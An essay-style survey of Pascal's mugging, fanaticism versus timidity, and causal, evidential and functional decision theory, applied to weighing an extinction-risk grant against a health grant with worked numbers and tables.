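Giving larger promises lower credence protects Pascal only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and let Pascal give a promise of x days a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)). The expected number of days is then less than a millionth of a day for every x. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2^x other muggers are silently making the same promise, which makes the expected value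 unlimited again. Pascal can include a factor of 2^x in the denominator too, but he is then choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants.

### A chain of better and better deals

A general rule that allows refusing to pay has problems of its own, even though refusing seems like the obvious answer. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a person on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

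| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she has traded a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost certainly won't work, and she dies that night.

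Beckstead and Thomas prove that the problem does not depend on these numbers. They call a theory timid if, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory is not timid, then for every ticket there is a better one that is slightly less likely to work, and a finite number of trades can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If "better than" is also transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than the first. Since this is true of any sure prize and any final probability, the theory is reckless, which is their word for almost the same thing as fanaticism. Every theory must therefore be timid, reckless or intransitive.

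Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity. Someone with intransitive rankings could accept all 50,000 trades and then prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could charge her to swap back and then offer the same trades again.

Timidity is more attractive, but they argue that its detailed implications are hard to accept. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rescue goes ahead and saves 1,000 lives. A changed version saves 10,000 if it goes ahead and works properly, but it has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 when it fails. This is surely better, because a rescue that goes ahead very probably saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Now suppose 1,000 such changes are made in total, each multiplying the lives saved by a success by ten and reducing the lives saved in a failure by one, while the failure rate stays at 1%. There is then a 9.9% chance of saving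 10^1,003 lives, and a failed rescue saves nobody. If a timid theory ranks this no higher than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, it implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

Timidity also makes the value of an act depend on places that the agent can't affect. We saw that if value has a ceiling, good lives elsewhere can make a rescue here nearly worthless. Beckstead and Thomas find a version of this problem in every timid theory. Suppose a distant galaxy might contain good lives, and we can't affect whether it does. In some cases like this, a follower of a timid theory must deny that it is better to create a trillion times as many lives here with a trillion times the probability.

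More ordinary kinds of caution do not prevent recklessness. On Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person might square the probability of a prize before multiplying it by the prize's value. This gives a one-in-a-trillion chance a weight of 10^-24, but making the prize a trillion times more valuable offsets the reduction.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020), Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his example, Dyson's Wager, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain or fund speculative research into computers made of positronium, an unstable kind of atom. According to *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, there is a tiny chance that her donation would make these computers possible and that people would use them to create arbitrarily many blissful lives. A fanatic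 funds the research if the number of lives is large enough.

Someone who always prefers to save the one life has to refuse attractive trades, such as some of those the devil offers. Wilkinson argues that such a person must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. They might accept a gamble with hundreds of lives at stake but refuse the same gamble when every number of lives is a billion times larger.

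His third argument concerns ancient Egypt. If additional good lives add less value when there have already been many, the choice between a safe project and a risky one today can depend on how many Egyptians there were and how well they lived. It seems absurd that a donor should have to research ancient Egypt before choosing. Wilkinson defends this argument in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections by Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell. A fourth problem is that a donor may have to prefer the safe project now, even though she knows she would prefer the risky one after studying the Egyptians, whatever she learned.

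These are serious problems, but fanaticism has comparable ones. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. They also argue that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Wilkinson's own argument that the expected value of the future is undefined is a problem only for people who put no limit on value. His defence shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism faces some problems, which is weaker than showing that fanaticism is true.

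### Ignoring tiny chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very improbable cases should be treated as having a probability of zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton defended this idea in 2014 and 2019 respectively. It lets Pascal keep his wallet without denying that a thousand happy days are a thousand times as good as one, and without needing a special formula for the probability that the mugger is honest.

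He does need a threshold. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, reports that the Marquis de Condorcet set it at about 10^-5, the mathematician Émile Borel at 10^-6 and Monton at 5 × 10^-16. Pascal's credence of 10^-16 is below all three. The foundation's one-in-a-trillion effect is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

The standard objection to any threshold for ignoring small probabilities is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out in ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these possibilities is extremely improbable, so if Pascal ignores each one, he ignores the ordinary danger of being knocked out. If a prize is a random length of time between zero and one year, every exact length has a probability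 of zero, so someone using a threshold would ignore every possible prize.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by discounting extreme outcomes instead of improbable ones. Like Wilkinson's Invariant Value Theory, their version ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to a small share of the probability at each end, but it keeps that share fixed instead of shrinking it to zero. This solves the problem of fine descriptions, because the mugger's strike is about equally bad whenever it comes. The outcomes in which he strikes at different moments therefore rank together, and their combined probability counts.

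The repaired view is still timid, and in an especially extreme way. If the threshold is 1 in 10 billion, then on this view a 1.1 in 10 billion chance of saving one person is better than a 0.9 in 10 billion chance of saving everyone who will ever live. A different threshold would have the same problem at a different probability.

### Replies that keep expected value

Other replies try to show that expected value, properly calculated, does not favour paying. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with the "leverage penalty", which he suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Only about one person in N can be in a unique position to decide the fate of N others, so one should divide the prior probability of a claim that puts someone in that position by N. If the mugger's claim would otherwise have probability c, the expected number of lives at stake is N × c/N = c,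 and naming a larger N no longer helps him.

Yudkowsky later criticised this solution with a story that *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* retells. A mugger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for five dollars, then tears open the sky to prove his powers. Someone who applies the penalty must reply that this is not enough evidence. Even if the display is a trillion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is not, it can raise the probability by a factor of at most a trillion, which is negligible compared with a googolplex. The penalty also applies only if the victims are people who might have been in the decision-maker's place, so a mugger who threatens to cause one person an astronomical amount of pain avoids it.

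The penalty would also reduce the value of the foundation's extinction-risk grant. If ten billion people alive now share the influence over 10^16 later people, only one person in a million could be in a position like theirs. Dividing by a million cuts the grant's value from 10,000 lives to 0.01. But we have excellent evidence that if humanity has a long future, we live early in it, so the penalty would amount to a reason to doubt that the future is long, as in the doomsday argument.

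Hiller and Hasan prefer to say that there might be many muggers. Perhaps another stranger will give Pascal 10^18 happy days because he refused to pay the mugger. Once Pascal considers this possibility, it seems to him no less likely than the mugger's story, so the two cancel out. This is like the objection to Pascal's wager that a god might reward only atheists.

The difficulty is that the probabilities have to match very closely. If paying has a 10^-16 chance of producing 10^18 happy days, refusing must have at least a 0.99 × 10^-16 chance of doing so, or paying is still worth more than the day given up to pay. With a promise of 10^24 days, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in 100 million. Yudkowsky had already made this point in 2007, warning that any tiny difference would dominate the calculation.

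Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's word should not count in favour of paying him. A being who can create quadrillions of happy days would hardly need ten livres, so his request is evidence that he is lying. This seems right, and it gives Pascal a good reason to keep his money. But Pascal would still have to make calculations about magical beings, because some other stranger might provide slightly better evidence. Hiller and Hasan accept that small risks count when the possibilities are not symmetrical. A car journey, for example, is more likely to make climate change worse than better, so its tiny expected harm is a reason against a frivolous drive.

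*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* uses functional decision theory (FDT) to argue that Pascal should ask what would happen if his way of deciding were one that pays, rather than what this one payment would achieve. Real muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would point bananas if people paid for that too. Similarly, a policy of paying for extravagant promises attracts liars. Once the mugger has torn open the sky, paying is reasonable, since nobody would go to that much trouble to steal five dollars.

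Suppose, using Bostrom's numbers, that a policy of paying makes liars a hundred times more common without changing the number of honest magicians. The probability that a mugger is honest falls from 10^-16 to 10^-18, so the promise of 10^18 days is worth only one day, the same as what the victim gives up by paying. But the mugger can promise 10^20 days instead. A reader of the post raised this objection, noting that the harms of a bad policy are ordinary while the possible benefit is astronomical. The post's author replied that the policy also affects people in other worlds who reason the same way, so its harms may be astronomical too. That reply could work, but it replaces the mugger's speculation with another one. The policy argument is most convincing where a threat exists only because somebody expects the victim to pay, a situation that also arises between agents who never meet.

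### When an argument about extinction is a mugging

Some researchers believe we face a risk of 15–20% this century, which is not a tiny probability. We can justify acting against it without fanaticism, just as we can justify wearing a seat belt. But one person's effect on the risk may be tiny. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with the 1 in 1,000,000 risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. If smaller sums are proportionally effective, a $1,000 donation has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting one.

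EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think voters are being mugged. The comparison works for the probability, but voters have a lot of evidence about how elections work, and the value of electing a better government is much less speculative than the value of 10^16 future lives.

Someone who discounts small probabilities has to decide whether to ignore improbable outcomes or the small chance that her own choice makes a difference. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%. Extinction and survival are then both quite probable whichever grant the foundation makes. If its director ignores only improbable outcomes, she ignores neither of these, and the extinction-risk grant is still worth 10,000 lives. To justify the health grant, she must instead ignore the one-in-a-trillion chance that her money makes the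 difference, as she did earlier. This rule does badly when many people follow it. If a billion donors could each lower the risk by one in a trillion, together they could lower it by one in a thousand, but each would decide that her contribution was negligible. On a noncausal theory, each donor might count the combined effect of all the donors whose choices are correlated with hers.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) turns an argument about extinction into a mugging. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that made Pascal's beer is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the £2 a one in a million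 chance of saving humanity. The combined chance is 10^-15, so with 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway. This lowers the value of the pint to 0.1 lives, or 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 days (the dialogue gives 200, apparently a slip), and he buys the pint. Thorstad's model gives 5 × 10^9 expected lives at a 20% risk per century. On that model, the pint would have added only about two and a half hours of life. That works out to around £7,000 per year of life, which is far worse value than the best health charities offer.

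The mugger then tells Pascal that everything he does is a mugging. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, the shop's bright orange packaging might one day irritate a politician into a rash decision. Pascal hopes that such risks balance out, but the mugger replies that they are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference would outweigh everything else about the journey. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks are symmetrical. This is plausible for the two shops, because Pascal has no evidence that either trip is riskier. Research on preventing pandemics is different, because we have ordinary reasons to expect it to lower the risk.

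### Whether a 1% credence is enough

Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagree about whether evidence of this sort supports a large enough probability. Thorstad argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell replied that this is not enough to make the stakes low. Even a 1% credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, just as a 1% credence in a safe future raised the value of removing this century's risk from v to about 21v in the earlier calculation. Chappell wrote that "what matters is whether any credible model entails extremely high stakes." He allowed an exception for cases where a comparable chance of something extremely bad cancels out the high-stakes possibility.

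Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in his December 2025 post. He objects that people who make it assign a probability such as 1% without giving new evidence. Hypotheses with high stakes are easy to invent. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils is a more serious hypothesis, but the versions behind the highest estimates combine several strong claims, such as a ten-thousandfold fall in risk that lasts for a million or a billion years. Thorstad does not find it obvious that the combination deserves a credence of 1%, or even 10^-15.

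He also points out that repeating the move lowers an argument's expected value each time. If an argument depends on three independent assumptions with 1% credence each, its expected value falls by a factor of a million. With eight such assumptions, the probability that all of them hold is 10^-16, which even Monton would ignore.

Chappell responded that Thorstad had misread him. He said that the 1% was an illustration, and that his point was that showing a high-stakes hypothesis to be probably false is not enough to dismiss it. He thinks the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols, and sees no reason to treat Thorstad's low starting probability as the default that others have to argue against. In a comment on the post, David Mathers added that most people want humanity to survive and may work towards it for a very long time, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. Thorstad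 answered that philosophers already know that uncertainty matters, and that he had left his readers to decide how improbable the hypothesis is.

Chappell is right about the logic, but whether 1% is enough depends on the other numbers. Suppose the foundation has 1% credence that 10^16 people will live if humanity survives, and expects almost no future people otherwise. The extinction-risk grant is then worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives, so the health grant, which saves 1,000, is better. The two grants would be equally good at a credence of 10%.

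With Bostrom's estimate of 10^32 lives from settling space, they would tie at a credence of 10^-17. Anyone can lower this credence further by imagining a larger future. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger whom Thorstad quotes, suggests that there might be 2^(1 quadrillion) happy minds, and that a one in a trillion chance of this would outweigh every ordinary estimate. If the foundation finds 10^32 lives 1% likely, the chance that its grant secures a future of that size is about 10^-14, which is above Monton's threshold. If its credence is only 10^-17, the chance is 10^-29, ten trillion times smaller than the chance on which Pascal gave up his wallet.

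## Choosing a rule for what depends on a decision

So far, the foundation's chance of preventing extinction has included only the effects of its own grant. Its director may also want to count the choices of foundations that think like hers, or what her choice suggests about humanity's prospects. CDT allows neither, while EDT, FDT and UDT each allow some additions of this kind but differ on which.

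### Why aren't you rich?

The best-known argument for the noncausal theories is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) sets out a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see in advance that taking one box does better on average, so followers of CDT knowingly make the choice that does worse. They conclude that taking one box is rational.

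Copies who cooperate also do better than copies who defect, and the copies need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make this point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where they consider it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. The earlier prisoner stayed silent for a similar reason, since her partner was 80% likely to match her.

Even a follower of CDT would promise to take one box if she could make a binding promise before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that followers of a correct theory should not need to bind themselves in advance. They use Derek Parfit's example of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she is going to pay him $1,000 there. Once she has arrived, paying gains her nothing under CDT or EDT. A follower of either theory knows this in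 advance, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. A follower of FDT would pay on arrival, so she can honestly promise to, and the driver takes her to the city.

They also describe a woman whom Death will visit tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, having perfectly predicted where she will be. Somebody offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. She values survival at $1,000,000, and using the coin to choose a city would give her a 50% chance of it. But under CDT she treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Whatever probability she gives to his being in Damascus, at least one city seems to offer a 50% or better chance of survival without the coin, so she doesn't buy it, and she dies.

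### Dominance and the better-stocked room

Causal decision theorists reply that taking both boxes dominates taking one. An option dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world fixed. Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

On the causal view, people who take one box are richer only because the predictor offered them more. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes how a causal decision theorist would instead compare people who were offered the same amount. Those who take both boxes do better than those who take one, whether the room they walk into contains $1,000 or $1,001,000. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests who endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better,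 but this is no evidence for CDT. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the character who takes both boxes concludes that the sign of a rational person is how much wealth she creates, not how much she ends up with.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance depends on what one holds fixed, which is the point in dispute. They compare changing the agent's choice while keeping an accurate prediction of it the same to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. If one instead holds fixed the match between choice and prediction, taking both boxes makes the agent poorer. They also think that Newcomb's problem is fair and Schwarz's dinner is not, because the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to which theory they believe. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whereas a diner can't get the five-star menu by ordering differently.

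### A game that followers of EDT lose

Weatherson describes a game in which followers of EDT foreseeably do worse than followers of one version of CDT. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it. She announces "up" or "down", and a predictor then guesses how the coin landed. The predictor has already forecast her plan for both results, almost certainly correctly, and wants to guess right. The player receives:

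| Coin | Announcement | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces "up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she announces "up", the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that she would say this whatever the coin showed. The announcement then reveals nothing about the coin, so the predictor guesses at random and she averages 34. If she announces "down", the predictor has foreseen that too and correctly guesses tails, so she gets 44. She therefore announces "down". Her announcements always reveal the coin's result, and she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42.

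Gallow's version of CDT adds up each announcement's payoffs under the two possible predictions. After tails, the total is 34 + 40 = 74 for "up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "down", so someone who follows the theory always announces "up". The predictor therefore learns nothing from her announcement, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

This doesn't show that CDT is better than EDT. Some other versions of CDT agree with EDT about this game, and the result depends on the prize of 400, which a player who has seen tails can no longer win. If that prize were below 60, followers of EDT would do better. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches, because it sometimes counts against EDT.

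A follower of UDT can still use it. She compares complete plans before the coin lands, so she always announces "up" when the prize is 400 and would switch plans if the prize fell below 60. Weatherson accepts that his example doesn't count against theories of this kind, though he thinks other arguments do.

### Smoking and the tickle defence

The standard counterexample to EDT is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

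If smoking would show that she has the lesion and refraining would show that she doesn't, the evidential values are $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT therefore refrains, even though this does nothing for her health. A follower of CDT or FDT smokes, because the lesion depends neither on her act nor on the output of her decision procedure.

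The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that the agent can feel the inclination to smoke before she chooses. This "tickle" already tells her what her choice would have told her about the lesion:

P(lesion | inclination and smoking) = P(lesion | inclination and not smoking)

If this is right, refraining is no longer good news, so a follower of EDT smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defence works here and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. The example requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires and a population that doesn't follow EDT, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

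The defence could also remove the noncausal part of an argument about extinction. Eells thought it led followers of EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the agent already knows the beliefs and desires on which the prediction was based. Similarly, the foundation's director might feel drawn to the extinction-risk grant and infer that similar directors feel the same. If she can infer everything about what they will do from her inclination, making the grant gives her no further evidence.

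Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, replies that similar agents also respond to their inclinations in similar ways. The director can infer from her own inclination what the others feel, but she learns how they tend to act on it only from her choice. Among a thousand other directors with the same inclination, she might expect 600 to make the extinction-risk grant if she makes it, and 400 if she doesn't. Even after she has accounted for her inclination, her choice then changes the number of other grants she expects by 200.

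A defender of the tickle defense could say that the agent also notices how she is responding before she acts. But by the time she is certain of her response, she has practically made up her mind. Wilkinson's reply seems right to me while she is still deciding, though how much evidence remains varies by case.

### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the tickle defence doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of the following holds:

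- She has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and will not pay on receiving the letter.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". Suppose a follower of EDT receives the letter. Given that she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000. Given that she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, however well she knows her own inclinations.

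Under CDT, she refuses. If p is her probability of having termites, she expects to lose p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and p × $1,000,000 if she refuses. Under FDT, she also refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average. People who would refuse are just as likely to have termites but lose $10,000 on average.

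The original version by Soares and Fallenstein involves larger sums. A researcher demands $100 million from an AI that trades shares and has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An AI that follows EDT loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse to pay.

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less, as a follower of EDT can point out, but only because the predictor writes to them when their houses are sound. Causal decision theorists make the same objection to the argument from riches, and it seems decisive here because nobody's payment or policy prevents termites.

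Isaacs and Levinstein think paying the blackmailer is a way of managing the news, which was Lewis's complaint about EDT in general. They describe a purer case, in which a captive named John will be tortured if a fair coin has landed tails. He goes through two rounds, and his memory is erased after each. In each round a light flashes. It is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light in any later round is red too. He knows he makes the same choice every time.

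John sees a red light. Paying can't affect the coin, but it is evidence that he paid in an earlier round, in which case the light is meaningless. In a version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in full, his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. A follower of EDT pays, although people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a migraine sufferer who wants evidence that he has paid a warning service to send false alarms. Such evidence would make each warning less worrying but wouldn't reduce the number of migraines.

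The example would also work without memory loss if twins who are sure to choose alike replaced the two rounds. It is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to use EDT to count correlated agents, because the rule that makes a copy's cooperation count also makes it worth paying a dollar to receive less worrying news.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Under FDT, one can cooperate with a copy, smoke, and refuse to pay for good news. But to compare her options, a follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if her decision function gave an output it cannot give. Philosophers call this kind of question a counterpossible. The function's output for a given problem is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. If the output is "one box", there is no possible world in which the same function gives "both boxes" for the same problem.

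In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz points out that mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but then accept everything that follows, however absurd. Followers of FDT who did the same could conclude that if the function had output "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty, and also that it would have contained a million dollars or a round square. It is also unclear what else would change if FDT gave a different answer to this problem. It might give different answers to other problems too, and an agent might then have to choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

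Schwarz also finds some of FDT's verdicts absurd. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists. Schwarz thinks we can get the attractive features of FDT without giving up CDT. For instance, people who care about their copies' prison sentences as much as their own will cooperate under CDT.

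A more recent post on the EA Forum, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, focuses on imperfect copies. Suppose I am in a prisoner's dilemma with my brother, who thinks somewhat as I do. To apply FDT, I need to know how his decision would differ if my function had a different output. I could use the probability that he cooperates given that I do, but EDT uses this same correlation, and it would bring back the smoking lesion problem. The author doubts that any other measure of similarity exists. Since few predictors run an exact copy of anyone's reasoning, the author concludes that FDT gives no definite answer even in Newcomb's problem.

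The post also imagines two predictors who always make the same forecasts. One looks for a gene that correlates with taking both boxes, and the other simulates the agent. Under FDT, the agent should take both boxes if the first predictor filled them and one box if the second did. It seems strange that the predictor's method should matter when the forecasts are always the same.

The most vivid objection to FDT is William MacAskill's Bomb case, which the post retells. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in 10^24 cases put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right-hand box. Under FDT, the agent takes the left-hand box. Someone with that policy faces a bomb only once in 10^24 cases and otherwise saves $100,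 so the policy looks better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10^26.

### Replies from defenders of FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they regard this as a technical problem. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT needs to answer only a narrow range of these questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ, and people already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

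This is a reasonable reply to the claim that such suppositions are meaningless. Before the agent finishes deliberating, she doesn't know her function's output, just as mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. It is a much weaker reply to the problem of my brother. Exact copies and good simulations are easy cases, but most of the agents in arguments about extinction are neither.

Followers of FDT do worse in some cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that somebody can always punish people for using a particular theory. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends solely on what the agent does in that problem. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

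One commenter on Schwarz's post defends FDT by saying that it does well more often than badly when predictors sometimes err. Another suggests that the agent who seems to face the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose choice determines whether the blackmail really happens. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real. The first defense seems better to me, because it applies to Bomb without requiring the agent to doubt what she sees. The hitchhiker who pays after reaching the city also sticks to a policy when it no longer benefits her. Anyone who thinks that she should pay, but that the agent in Bomb should not burn, needs to explain the difference.

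Most academic philosophers have not been persuaded by FDT. Soares and Fallenstein themselves call CDT the modern academic standard, and the EA Forum post claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. But Isaacs and Levinstein note that the right choice in Newcomb's problem remains controversial. Rejecting FDT therefore does not settle whether CDT is correct.

### Sorting the links in an argument

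Someone judging an argument about extinction can classify its links without settling all this first. For each link, she can ask whether it would remain if the foundation's director chose by tossing a coin. The grant would still lower the risk of extinction, and other foundations might still read about it and copy it, so these links are causal. But the result of a coin toss would be no evidence of what similar directors had independently decided, so that link is noncausal. For each noncausal link, she can then ask whether it depends on a shared way of deciding or only on a correlation.

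| Link in the argument | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant lowers the risk of extinction | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Other foundations read about the grant and copy it | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Near-copies independently make the same decision | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Foundations with similar backgrounds tend to choose alike | Does not count | Counts | Counts only so far as they share a way of deciding |
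| Making the grant is a sign that humanity is careful | Does not count | Counts, unless the director's inclination already shows this | Does not count, unless the carefulness depends on her way of deciding |
| Refusing a threat that has arrived makes such threats less likely to have been made | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

The third row needs only the principle that near-copies should cooperate, which one can accept without accepting the other implications of EDT or FDT. Someone unsure which theory is right can also give weight to several of them.

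Suppose that ten foundations, including the director's, follow the same written procedure and always make the same choice. Another 990 have similar backgrounds, and each is 20 percentage points more likely to make the extinction-risk grant if the director's foundation does. Each grant lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

| What she counts | Additional extinction-risk grants if she makes hers | Reduction in the risk of extinction |
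|---|---|---|
| Only what her grant causes | 1 | 1 × 10^-12 |
| Near-copies as well | 10 | 1 × 10^-11 |
| Every correlated foundation | 10 + 0.2 × 990 = 208 | 2.08 × 10^-10 |

If she is risk neutral, she makes the extinction-risk grant in all three cases. If she ignores chances below 1 in 10^10, she makes the health grant under CDT or if she counts only near-copies, and the extinction-risk grant under EDT. Under FDT, her choice depends on how many of the 198 additional grants from similar foundations result from a shared way of deciding. She needs at least 90 such grants to reach her threshold, and nobody has yet explained how to work out how many there are.

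## Estimating how many other decisions go with one's own

Unlike the director in the last example, a real one would have to estimate how many foundations resemble hers and how strongly their choices are correlated with her own. For each group of agents she needs N, the number who face a similar decision, and δ, the amount by which her choice shifts the probability of theirs:

δ = P(another agent chooses A | she chooses A) − P(another agent chooses A | she does not)

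N × δ is then the number of additional agents she should expect to choose A if she does. If 10^14 agents face a similar decision and δ is 1%, she should expect 10^12 more of them to choose as she does. With that many agents, the expected additional choices outnumber her own whenever δ is above 1 in 10^14.

Oesterheld (2017) relies on this arithmetic in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. He supposes that 99.99% of the agents in the universe are not correlated with us at all, because they have never considered this kind of reasoning. If a billion agents remain and δ is 1% for each, cooperating is still evidence that 10 million more will cooperate.

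Small groups need much stronger correlations. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, 20 people who cannot communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if all give and $5 if all take. Giving costs a player $5 and brings her an expected 19 × $2 × δ, so on EDT she gives only if δ is above about 13%. With a million players, she would give if δ were above 0.00025%.

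### How much one choice reveals

The director's choice can be evidence about other directors, like a toss of the coin with an unknown bias. Suppose she has no idea what share of similar agents would make the extinction-risk grant and regards every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she then sees k of them decide, and s of them make the grant, the probability that the next one makes it is (s + 1)/(k + 2). This formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession. If she treats her own choice as one more observation, the probability becomes (s + 2)/(k + 3) if she makes the grant and (s + 1)/(k + 3) if she doesn't. The difference is

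δ = 1/(k + 3)

| Choices she has already observed | δ | Additional agents expected, out of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| 97 | 1% | 10^12 |
| 9,997 | 0.01% | 10^10 |
| 999,997 | 0.0001% | 10^8 |

A decision-maker's own choice gives her more evidence about other agents the less she already knows about them. Oesterheld similarly argues that cooperation based on correlated decisions matters little on Earth, because we usually have plenty of other evidence about what the people around us will do and our own decisions add little.

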